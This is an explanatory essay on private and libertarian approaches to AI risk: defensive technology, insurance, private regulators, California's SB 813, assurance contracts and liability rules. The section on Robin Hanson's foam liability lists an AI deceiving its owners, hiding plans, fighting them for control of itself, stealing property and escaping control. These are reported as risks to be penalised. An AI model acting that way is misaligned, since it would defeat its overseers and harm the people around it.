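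Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Big Think that he doesn't find the idea of "defensive" technology very coherent, because it leaves open who is defending themselves against what. A government, for example, can describe surveillance as defence. Buterin admits that some technologies are both defensive and offensive, but he thinks the distinction is still useful. It seems useful for air filters, but its value is much less clear for advanced AI, because hospitals and hackers can use the same model.

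### Preventing disasters without a lockdown

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build on d/acc in The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays. They fear that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI makes their work unnecessary. Drago and Laine think the most likely way to bring this about is a common AI safety proposal to lock down the laboratories and put a single authority in charge, since that authority would control both the technology and much of the economy. They also expect that the public would accept a lockdown after a terrorist attack or a serious accident involving AI. They therefore see preventing disasters as a way to protect liberty, because technology that removes the danger also removes a reason for governments to centralise.

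They summarise their programme as "avert, diffuse, democratize". To avert disasters, they would combine several imperfect defences. If four independent barriers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, get past all of them. Real barriers are rarely independent, since an attacker who beats one may be able to beat the others, but together they can still be much stronger than any one alone.

To guard against an engineered pandemic, companies that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences, health officials would test sewage for fast-spreading infections, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would slow the spread. AI would guard against hackers by rewriting old code and checking incoming messages for fraud. Drago and Laine also want more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers give them.

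To diffuse AI, they would build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. They would also help small businesses run their own models, adapt them to local knowledge and keep control of their data. To democratise institutions, they suggest faster courts, tighter campaign finance rules and AI systems that track lobbying.

They don't expect people to remain competitive with AI for ever, but they want to extend the period in which people and AI work together, which they thought would last at least a few years. As evidence, they used the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to estimate that it would take almost seven years for AI to become able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Progress now looks faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with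 about every seven months since 2019.

Drago and Laine oppose a lockdown, but their programme is not entirely voluntary either. They want governments to fund defensive projects on the model of Operation Warp Speed, make DNA suppliers check who their customers are, and ban research that creates pathogens capable of causing pandemics. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. DNA screening shows why they want some of these laws. It was voluntary when they wrote, so a terrorist could buy from any supplier that didn't screen its orders. Drago and Laine would force a small number of suppliers to screen so that governments have less reason to use coercion against everyone who builds AI.

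### Whether defence can keep up with attack

These plans assume that defenders can keep pace with attackers. Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, objects that destroying things takes fewer resources than protecting them. One match can burn down a house that took a year to build. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry that blowing up a place has always been easier than keeping it in order. The attacker also needs only one success, and one unfixed weakness may be enough. If a hospital's software has 1,000 weaknesses and its staff have a 99.9% chance of fixing each one, there is still about a 63% chance that they will miss at least one.

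Supporters of d/acc can accept that an attack costs less than a defence and still expect the defence to be worth buying. If an attack costs $1 million and protection against it costs $50 million, a rich country can easily afford the protection, which may also work against the next hundred attackers. An air filter, for example, can remove viruses that nobody has identified yet. Software repairs are even better value, because a company can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines. The d/acc programme aims to spend money where it would shift the balance towards defence, so it doesn't require defence to be naturally stronger.

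Some evidence suggests that attackers have less of an advantage than they seem to. Schneier on Security's *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017) discusses research by Rebecca Slayton, who pointed out that a cyberattack involves much more than finding and exploiting a weakness. Buterin gives the example of cryptocurrency, where anyone who could break into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money was not stolen for over a decade. But both examples date from when attackers had to do most of the work themselves, and AI can now do more of it.

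AI can help defenders as well, particularly if they get it first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave the selected organisations a head start over criminals, but that depended on Anthropic choosing to limit the release. If a holdout developer releases a similar model to everyone at once, a small hospital has to repair its software while criminals search it for weaknesses.

Biological defence is harder because a virus copies itself, while someone has to pay for filters and install them one building at a time. Buterin has argued that strong defences in one area can make up for an attacker's advantage in another. This is sometimes true in war, where a strong navy may protect a country with a weak army, but secure computers won't help much against a biological virus that is already spreading.

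The speed of AI progress may matter more than the cost of defence. Buterin is encouraged by how people dealt with smog and the hole in the ozone layer, which earlier technology had caused. But those problems developed over decades, which left time to respond, and much of the response consisted of binding government rules, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A sudden advance in AI might leave no such time. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that whoever made a large enough leap first could find further improvements before anyone else and take over everything.

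Buterin, who devised d/acc, doesn't rely on voluntary funding alone. He has since said that the most compelling objection to his original essay was that very powerful AI may be only a few years away. For that case he supports legal liability and, if necessary, a temporary limit on computing power. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he has also proposed mandatory sharing of technology.

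Defensive technologies such as firewalls and air filters can't prevent some of the harms that worry people, because those harms involve no attack. A developer can win most of the market with a better product, and an employer can replace its accountants with software. Donors can fund rival models and tools that make accountants more productive, but customers and employers still have to choose them.

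## The case for private rules: insurance, audits and conditional contracts

Defensive tools protect people from what a developer releases, but they leave the developer free to release it. Supporters of private governance also want to influence what gets released. They think insurers, auditors and industry bodies can write rules for developers and enforce them through contracts, faster than a legislature could and with more technical knowledge. A lot of ordinary commerce works this way. A bank won't normally give a mortgage unless the buyer insures the house, and an insurer may refuse if the wiring is dangerous, so the buyer hires an electrician.

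### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages customers' accounts, and wants insurance against expensive mistakes by the agent. If the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a $500 million claim, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The insurer adds 30% for its costs and profit and asks for $13 million a year.

The insurer then offers to cut the premium to $6.5 million if a person has to approve large payments, because it expects this to halve the chance of a claim. The approvals would cost the developer $3 million a year, which is less than the saving, so the developer agrees. The insurer sends inspectors to check that staff actually review the payments, because it will lose money if they don't. As claims come in from other developers, the insurer learns which precautions work and changes its conditions.

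Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang proposed this approach for frontier AI in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025). They want standards that set out what developers should do, audits that check whether they do it, and insurance that makes carelessness expensive. They hope this will make AI safer without slowing its development much. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but it has good precedents.

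In the 1890s, American fire insurers had little experience of electric lighting and were worried about it. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, set up a laboratory in 1894 with insurers' support that became Underwriters Laboratories. To get the laboratory's mark, a manufacturer submits a product, and engineers test it against a published standard. If it passes, inspectors keep visiting the factory to check that the product hasn't changed. Manufacturers accepted this because insurers and buyers preferred products with the mark. Those that refused could still sell untested lamps, at least until building codes began to require tested equipment.

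The nuclear industry is a closer match for frontier AI, because it has few companies and a single accident can be disastrous. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant. INPO sends experienced staff, some borrowed from other companies, to inspect and score each plant. It keeps the scores from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a low score is embarrassing in front of peers. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the scores in setting premiums.

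This pressure didn't always work. INPO's inspectors spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and its top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thinks INPO's influence depended partly on having the regulator behind it. Most nuclear operators were also local monopolies at the time, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another, which AI developers can't count on.

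### Disasters too large to insure

An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so it caps what each policy pays. In the earlier example, a company's new model had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. If the company's policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay 1% of that, or $10 million, and sets the premium a little higher. But the expected damage is $10 billion, about a thousand times the premium. The premium therefore gives the company almost no reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

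Larger pools of money help only up to a point. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

American law has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. Private insurers price the risk and inspect the plants, but the Act requires operators to buy the insurance and limits their liability.

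Customers, lenders and landlords may insist that a developer buy insurance, but a well-funded developer can refuse, do without them, and bear the risk itself. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers, but that would be state coercion.

### Private regulators

Auditors don't need enough capital to pay for a disaster, because their job is to check a developer's work. Someone still has to decide what they check, and developers need a reason to give them access.

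Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed the best-known answer. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, say that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into workable rules for AI. But if industry writes the standards, private companies end up making choices about values that voters should control. They want to divide the work:

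1. The government sets the result it wants. For AI used in hiring, this might be that the software doesn't put any group at an unjustified disadvantage.
2. Organisations apply for licences to act as private regulators, and show that their methods achieve this result. They can be businesses or non-profits.
3. The government requires every employer that uses hiring software to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets the employer choose which one.
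4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the employer and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators and can take away their licences.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better ways of regulating. For example, a private regulator for banks could build an AI to sample a bank's transactions continuously, a tool that a government agency would be unlikely to develop. The same regulator could work in many countries if each licensed it.

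Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. AI auditors might be in an even weaker position, since an auditor with five large clients could lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators. That could work if officials can measure the result, as with fraudulent payments, but they can't measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

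Their plan does reach holdouts, because it is mandatory for developers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market as a game, assumes that the government has enough power to make every company use a regulator before deploying an advanced system. The market determines only which regulator each company uses.

### Audits in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. In return, if someone else misused a certified developer's AI, the people harmed couldn't sue the developer in tort. If a criminal used the AI to break into a hospital, the hospital would normally have a claim only against the criminal.

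Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People swindled over the phone can't sue the phone company for it, and he thinks AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone. He also thinks tort law is an expensive way to help victims. By the estimates he cites, they receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with 85% under America's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

He would certify companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost every week. Certification would then cover a company's security, research practices and internal use of AI as well as its products.

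In June 2026, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system, and that even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to pass. A private body with published standards would at least let developers know what was required of them.

But his proposal appeals to developers only to the extent that they fear being sued. Few will pay for certification if courts rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, because a safe harbour from such suits would then be worth little. A serious threat of suits would make certification attractive, but that attraction comes from state coercion. A developer that declined certification would keep its ordinary legal risk and could carry on as before. The hospital, however, would lose its claim against a certified developer even if it never agreed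 to the exchange.

### What SB 813 requires

California put a weaker version of this idea into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to create a system for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the results.

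The law doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California, or require auditors to seek the designation. A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors. From 2029, only those on a state register may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law, and they must keep their records for at least ten years.

A developer gains a modest benefit from an audit. If someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could treat the audit as a sign that the developer was careful and still find it liable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, though courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. According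 to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of the bill offered a more valuable benefit, a legal presumption that could have protected certified developers in civil suits.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it expected California's standards to conflict with national and international ones (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

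SB 813 may still be useful, because an insurer, bank or large customer could demand an audit from one of the designated organisations without having to judge the auditor's competence for itself. But a developer that doesn't want an audit can refuse. That November, a state report on which Hadfield advised recommended making independent verification mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

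### Agreeing to slow down if others do

Insurers and auditors deal with one developer at a time, but a developer may be willing to take a precaution only if its rivals do the same. An assurance contract is meant for this situation. Each company promises to take the precaution, and the promise is binding only if enough others sign, just as backers of a crowdfunding project pay only if it reaches its target.

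Suppose five developers are considering a six-month delay to test their next models. Each developer that delays loses $100 million in sales. But it also makes an accident less likely, which is worth $40 million to each of the five, since an accident would damage the whole industry. Their gains and losses would be as follows.

| Companies that delay | Result for each one that delays | Result for each one that doesn't |
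|---|---|---|
| None | No company delays | $0 |
| One | Loses $60 million | Gains $40 million |
| Four | Gains $60 million | Gains $160 million |
| All five | Gains $100 million | Every company delays |

All five companies would be better off if they all delayed, but a company that delays alone loses $60 million. An assurance contract that takes effect only when all five have signed removes that risk. But a company that expects another to refuse has no particular reason to sign, and if they all expect a refusal, the contract never takes effect.

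In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signed if the contract fails. Suppose the payment is $10 million each. A company that signs gains $100 million if the other four also sign, and $10 million if any of them refuses. It gains nothing by refusing, so it does better by signing and doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do. If all five sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

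Now suppose one company thinks it is about to overtake the others and expects to make $300 million by carrying on. It refuses the $10 million offer, so the contract fails, the sponsor pays the other four companies $40 million in total, and nobody delays.

The sponsor could try again with a contract that needs only four signatures. The four would then delay and gain $60 million each, while the holdout would gain $160 million plus any customers it took from them. If the four each lost more than $60 million of business to the holdout, they would have been better off without a contract. The lower threshold also weakens Tabarrok's incentive, because a company that expects the other four to sign makes more by refusing ($160 million) than by signing ($100 million).

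The example's assumption that every delay reduces the risk by the same amount is also optimistic, because a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If a company signed the agreement and then released its model early, the others could sue it. Alternatively, each company could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it broke the agreement. But competition law might be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Ball warns that developers could face antitrust trouble even for sharing safety information directly. So an assurance contract that works without state coercion may still need the state's permission.

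### Sharing the winnings

A developer might be less desperate to win the AI race if the winner had to share its profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. For example, a company that promised half of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion) would owe $500 billion on a profit of $2.1 trillion. The money could support people whose work AI had replaced.

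The promise has little expected cost now because most companies don't expect to earn anything like that much. It would be hard to enforce later because somebody would need a legal right to sue, and the defendant would be one of the richest organisations in history, with a strong incentive to move profits elsewhere before they counted. Even if the company paid in full, it would still control the AI. A company that hadn't made the promise would owe nothing if it won the race.

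*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* builds on a mathematical model in which two developers may race even when the risk of disaster makes the expected result negative for both, because each fears coming second. All three remedies in that model, including windfall clauses, need somebody with the power to impose them. The paper's proposal is meant to work without such an enforcer.

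A matchmaker would introduce developers that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research. Suppose a deal is worth $200 million to each of two developers, but by speeding them up it adds $50 million to the expected damage from unsafe AI. The matchmaker charges each developer $25 million and spends the money on alignment research. After the first deal, they might bypass the matchmaker to save the fee. But the matchmaker would then exclude them from future deals, each worth $175 million to each developer after the fee. Diamond traders have long enforced agreements in a similar way, by refusing to deal with people who cheat.

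This plan funds safety research by helping developers go faster, so its value depends on what that research achieves. By the proposal's own account, if the research also makes AI more capable, arranging more deals makes things worse. The matchmaker would have to start well before AI became dangerous, and doubling the number of deals might shorten the time needed by only about 30%. All of this comes from an untested mathematical model. A developer that needs no partners could ignore both the matchmaker and its research.

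### Bargaining over data

Journalists, scientists and artists also produce information that AI developers want. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that these producers should sell it collectively.

A local newspaper has little bargaining power on its own because its archive adds almost nothing to a large AI model. A developer can offer a few dollars or do without it. If 1,000 newspapers appoint one organisation to negotiate for all of them, the developer has more to lose by refusing a deal. The organisation could demand payment, limits on how the developer uses the articles, and reports on that use. The newspapers would also have to stop developers from copying the articles without permission, or developers would have no need to negotiate.

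Vincent and colleagues think this would spread power as well as income. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and most of the profit goes to whoever has the money and computing power to exploit it. They fear that, in the extreme case, one or a few companies could end up with most of society's wealth and information. They doubt that regulation alone would prevent this, because AI companies have so much political influence. Open models might not be enough either if the best closed models stay ahead or if people need a lot of capital to profit from open ones.

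This kind of bargaining gives people outside the AI industry some of the leverage workers have when they can threaten to strike. It could help a journalist whose articles train the software that competes with her, but it would do little for a warehouse worker who has no valuable data to withhold.

Collective licensing also needs help from the law. A group of newspapers that sets a joint price may violate antitrust rules, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions. A contract binds a developer that signs a licence, but the newspapers need copyright law or technical barriers to stop one that copies the articles without signing. Even then, they can only withhold what a developer doesn't already have. A holdout that copied their archives years ago may need only the new articles, and it might decide it can manage without them.

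## The libertarian argument for stopping a developer by force

A developer that signs no contracts can still expose everyone else to its systems. Libertarians oppose force against peaceful people, but nearly all of them allow it against someone who attacks first. Some think a developer that endangers everyone has attacked first.

Suppose a man stacks dynamite against the wall of his neighbour's house. It stays on his own land, he means no harm, and it may never explode. Few libertarians would tell the neighbour to wait for the explosion before doing anything. The argument about AI has the same form:

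1. People may use force to stop aggression against someone's body or property.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk without their consent can count as aggression, even if the harm never happens.
3. Some AI development exposes everyone to such a risk.

If all three premises are true, force against that development is a kind of self-defence. The developer has threatened nobody, but on this view its imposition was the first use of force, and the state is responding to it. The argument doesn't apply to a company that merely takes people's customers or jobs by offering something better. It also leaves open who should use the force. A citizen acting alone could easily misjudge the danger, which is a good reason to leave the decision to a court that has heard both sides.

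Libertarians rarely dispute the first premise. They disagree sharply about the second, and the third depends on forecasts.

### Nozick on risk

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, has a long chapter on the second premise. Nozick pictures rights as a boundary around each person. He asks why people should be forbidden to cross someone's boundary if they pay full compensation afterwards, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off.

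Nozick's most interesting answer is that a society may forbid acts that people would fear even with a guarantee of full compensation. Someone who breaks an arm in a fall and receives $2,000 might feel lucky. But if a stranger says he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, everyone would worry, and nobody would compensate the people who were never attacked for their fear.

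He also argues that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may not have enough money to compensate the victim. Requiring only full compensation also gives all the profit to whoever crosses the boundary. If a company would pay up to $1 billion to do something to a town, and the residents would accept $100 million, they might have bargained for half of the $900 million difference. If the company acts first and pays them $100 million later, it keeps the whole difference.

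But Nozick doesn't want to forbid every crossing that lacks consent. People cause accidents, and sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance. Asking everyone can also take more effort than the act is worth.

Risk is harder for Nozick, because he has to say how small a chance of harm still violates someone's rights. He considers multiplying the chance by the size of the harm and forbidding any action for which the result reaches some limit. But libertarians in his tradition hold that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, which suggests setting the limit at a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is a penny's worth of expected harm, so that limit would forbid driving past a pedestrian. Nozick admits that he can't find a principled place to set the limit.

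He sees three ways to treat a risky act:

| Rule | What happens if nobody is harmed | Difficulty when the risk is everyone's death |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the act | The person who did it still faces punishment | Someone must judge the risk in advance |
| Allow it, and pay those it harms | Nobody gets anything | Nobody is left to pay or to collect |
| Allow it, and pay everyone it puts at risk | Everyone keeps the payment | The payments may be enormous |

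Paying only the people harmed is the easiest rule to run, and ordinary tort law works roughly this way. Since nobody can compensate the dead, Nozick suggests that for risks of death the next best rule may be to pay everyone who faces the risk. He adds that people could also benefit from a payment to their estates by selling the right to it while alive. That wouldn't work for human extinction, because no buyer would expect to collect.

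Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. Almost everyone drives, so a society that forbids an epileptic to drive puts him at a serious disadvantage and should help him, perhaps by paying for taxis. But neighbours who stop a factory from using an unusually dangerous process don't owe its owner the lost profit, provided he has other ways to earn a living. A frontier developer that could sell less dangerous systems looks much more like the factory owner than the epileptic.

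### Paying people before the disaster

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, has applied the pay-everyone rule to AI. He argues that it is a form of theft to take a huge risk with other people's lives, keep the gains if it succeeds, and leave them with the losses if it fails. He thinks AI developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", just as drivers buy insurance for damage they couldn't pay for themselves.

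Under Soares's version of insurance, the developer pays the people at risk directly, before any accident. Ordinary insurance pays only afterward, so an insurer would sell a developer cheap cover against human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. If the developer can't afford the advance payments, it has to make its system safer or stop.

One reader of the proposal estimated that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year. The reader started with a 0.38% chance that AI causes an apocalypse before 2100, the median estimate of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The reader then valued the world at $2,000 trillion, 20 times its annual output of roughly $100 trillion at the time. The expected loss is 0.38% of that value, or $7.6 trillion, which the reader divided into 77 equal yearly payments.

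That is about twice what Anthropic's reported computing commitments average per year, so the largest developers together might manage it. But the result changes in direct proportion to the risk:

| Chance of catastrophe before 2100 | Total owed | Owed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $7.6 trillion | $99 billion |
| 3% (AI experts in the same forecasting tournament) | $60 trillion | $780 billion |
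| 10% (a common estimate among worried researchers) | $200 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Apocalypse insurance is an affordable tax if the risk is 0.01%. If the risk is 10%, it is effectively a ban, because no industry could pay 2.6% of world output every year before making any profit. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether Soares is proposing a tax or a ban.

The value assigned to the world is also debatable. A payment of $99 billion a year, shared among 8 billion people, is about $12 each, which seems very little for a chance of being killed. The reader called the valuation a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. Valuing each life at $1 million, far below the figures American agencies use, would quadruple every payment in the table.

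Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI creates, which opens a loophole. A company could promise humanity 91% of that wealth instead of 90%. The extra 1% might cover the whole premium, even though the company would have given nobody any money and would be as dangerous as before.

Soares would prefer to enforce payment without violence, by having businesses refuse to trade with any developer that hadn't paid, as they might refuse to deal with a known thief. He doubts that the world can organise this, so he supports a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by governments. He calls the halt a last resort and doesn't expect it to work either.

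### Paying for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about AI than Soares, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't. In *Foom Liability* he considers a "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong. He thinks for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and gets caught. If developers had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also take more care to avoid the disaster.

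Noema's proposal about smaller accidents rests on the same idea, as does one for punitive damages from the Institute for Law & AI. Hanson would make developers liable however careful they had been, as American law does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He would also make them carry insurance. The damages would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm the victims suffered. M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. They are that the AI:

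- was improving itself
- acted as an agent
- could do a wide range of tasks
- deceived people intentionally
- had owners who monitored it negligently
- had values that changed greatly
- fought its owners for control of itself
- stole other people's property

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 2, and an AI does $50 million of damage. If one warning sign contributed, the developer owes $60 million × 2, or $120 million. If five did, it owes $60 million × 2⁵, or $1.92 billion. If all eight did, it owes about $15 billion.

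A court can apply the formula without agreement on the chance of extinction, and a developer whose systems never misbehave pays no damages. That is a big advantage over apocalypse insurance. But lawmakers would still argue about M and F, and insurers would have to estimate the risk to set premiums. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. And damages would come too late if the first AI to attempt an escape succeeds.

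A response on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, says the idea looked at first like a near-total ban but on reflection seemed preferable to a pause. It suggests that the most ambitious laboratories carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. At $100 billion each, seven developers would together need insurance equal to the total capital of the world's reinsurers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a foom to kill everyone, said Hanson's scheme might help if it applied worldwide. Otherwise, a developer could move to a country without it. The scheme is still state coercion, though much milder than a ban.

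### Who decides what counts as a serious risk

Many libertarians would reject both plans because the plans punish people for harm that hasn't happened. Murray Rothbard would allow force only against a threat that was "palpable, immediate, and direct". Once Nozick let people use force against activities they feared, Rothbard said, "the sky is the limit". A government could call almost anything risky, from a new medicine to an unpopular newspaper.

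Warren (2026) develops this objection in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*. An armed robber trying to enter a house has started an attack, even if his gun later turns out to be empty. Known robbers who meet for pizza have made a burglary more likely, but they haven't attacked anyone. Warren thinks these cases differ in kind, and that people may use force only against the armed robber. He also objects that Nozick allows force when too little is known to say whether a procedure is risky. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on this kind of uncertainty, because nobody has built such a system and recorded how often it fails.

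Training an AI model doesn't fall clearly on either side of Warren's line, because the developer isn't attacking anyone but is doing something much more consequential than eating pizza. Warren concedes that his approach wouldn't obviously justify laws against drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, and a developer that trains a system it may not be able to control resembles a dangerous experimenter. A theory of rights that can't explain why police may stop a drunk driver before he hits someone seems too narrow to settle what they may do about AI.

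Even strict theories of rights often make an exception for catastrophe. In Warren's example, Professor Evil has a machine that can destroy reality at the press of a button, and Warren would allow people to kill him to save the world. But everyone in that example knows what the button does, whereas some AI researchers think their field is building such a machine and others think the idea is absurd.

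Libertarians who accept the second premise therefore need to limit officials' discretion. One option is to make officials prove in court that a particular system is dangerous, using evidence the developer can challenge. Another is to expect anyone who does something potentially disastrous to publish their precautions and admit independent inspectors. Refusing an inspection would count as evidence against the developer, as it might for someone building a nuclear reactor in a garage. This second option catches more of the dangerous projects, but it puts more of the burden of proof on people who may have done nothing wrong.

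A court would also have to distinguish AI from the many ordinary activities that put strangers at risk. Spread evenly over 77 years, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year. An American's chance of dying on the roads is roughly 1 in 8,500 per year, and hardly anyone calls all driving aggression. So at 0.38%, the size of the risk to each person isn't enough to justify force. At 10%, the yearly risk is about 1 in 770, far above what people accept from traffic. Even at the lower figure, AI differs from driving because everyone would die together, leaving nobody to recover or learn from the mistake.

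### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

Michael Huemer argues from the consequences of extinction rather than the rights of its victims. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he calls his argument one of the few strong ones against libertarianism and asks readers to find a good reply.

If humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, about 100 trillion more people will live. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives. Huemer then argues that technology keeps making it cheaper and easier to do things on a large scale, and that nearly every powerful tool can also do harm, so a single person may eventually be able to kill everyone.

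Huemer argues that people vary enough that someone among 8 billion will think destroying everything is a good idea, even if people aren't generally wicked. If only one person in a billion would try it in a given year, we should expect eight attempts that year. When a commenter suggested teaching people to be more responsible, Huemer replied that laws and upbringing already make murder rare, but couldn't make attempts to cause extinction rare enough.

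He considers four responses:

| Option | Huemer's view |
|---|---|
| Tightly control the few most dangerous technologies | It has worked so far, but there may soon be too many to control or predict |
| Build defences | Destruction is usually cheaper than protection |
| Watch everyone all the time, including officials | It might work, but it would end privacy |
| Something better | He leaves this blank and asks for suggestions |

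Several readers objected that governments have killed far more people than lone criminals have. Huemer agreed, but said this didn't solve the problem of how to stop the criminals. His surveillance option also covers officials because governments are dangerous too, but he doesn't explain who would watch the people running the system.

Huemer's argument would justify surveillance of innocent people, which Nozick's reasoning about risky acts wouldn't, because a person who owns a computer and has no plans to misuse it has imposed nothing on anyone. Huemer's argument is less alarming for frontier AI because only a few companies can train the most capable models, so the first option in the table is still available. It becomes much more troubling if anyone can eventually run a system that can kill millions of people.

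### What the public has agreed to

All these arguments would fail if the people at risk had consented. But a developer can't obtain everyone's consent. Some people would accept a small chance of death for $1 million, while a billionaire who already has all she wants might refuse any payment. If everyone had a veto, one refusal would stop a project. The same rule would let one person stop all air travel, because planes can crash onto people who never agreed to the risk.

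Nozick discusses a way around this proposed by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Drivers, for example, endanger others and accept the same danger in return. Advanced AI doesn't fit this bargain well, since a few companies would put billions of people at risk, and most of those people impose no comparable risk on the companies.

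A patient with an incurable disease might gladly accept the risk from AI for the chance of a treatment, and she hasn't consented to a ban. A strict libertarian would answer that she has no right to a treatment nobody has invented, but her neighbours do have a right not to be killed. This reply is consistent, but it will seem harsh to anyone who thinks deaths from delayed treatments matter as much as deaths from AI.

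The best-known public appeal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, among the signatories, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that they include five Nobel laureates. Support crosses party lines, but the signatories chose themselves and make up about nine in a million people worldwide.

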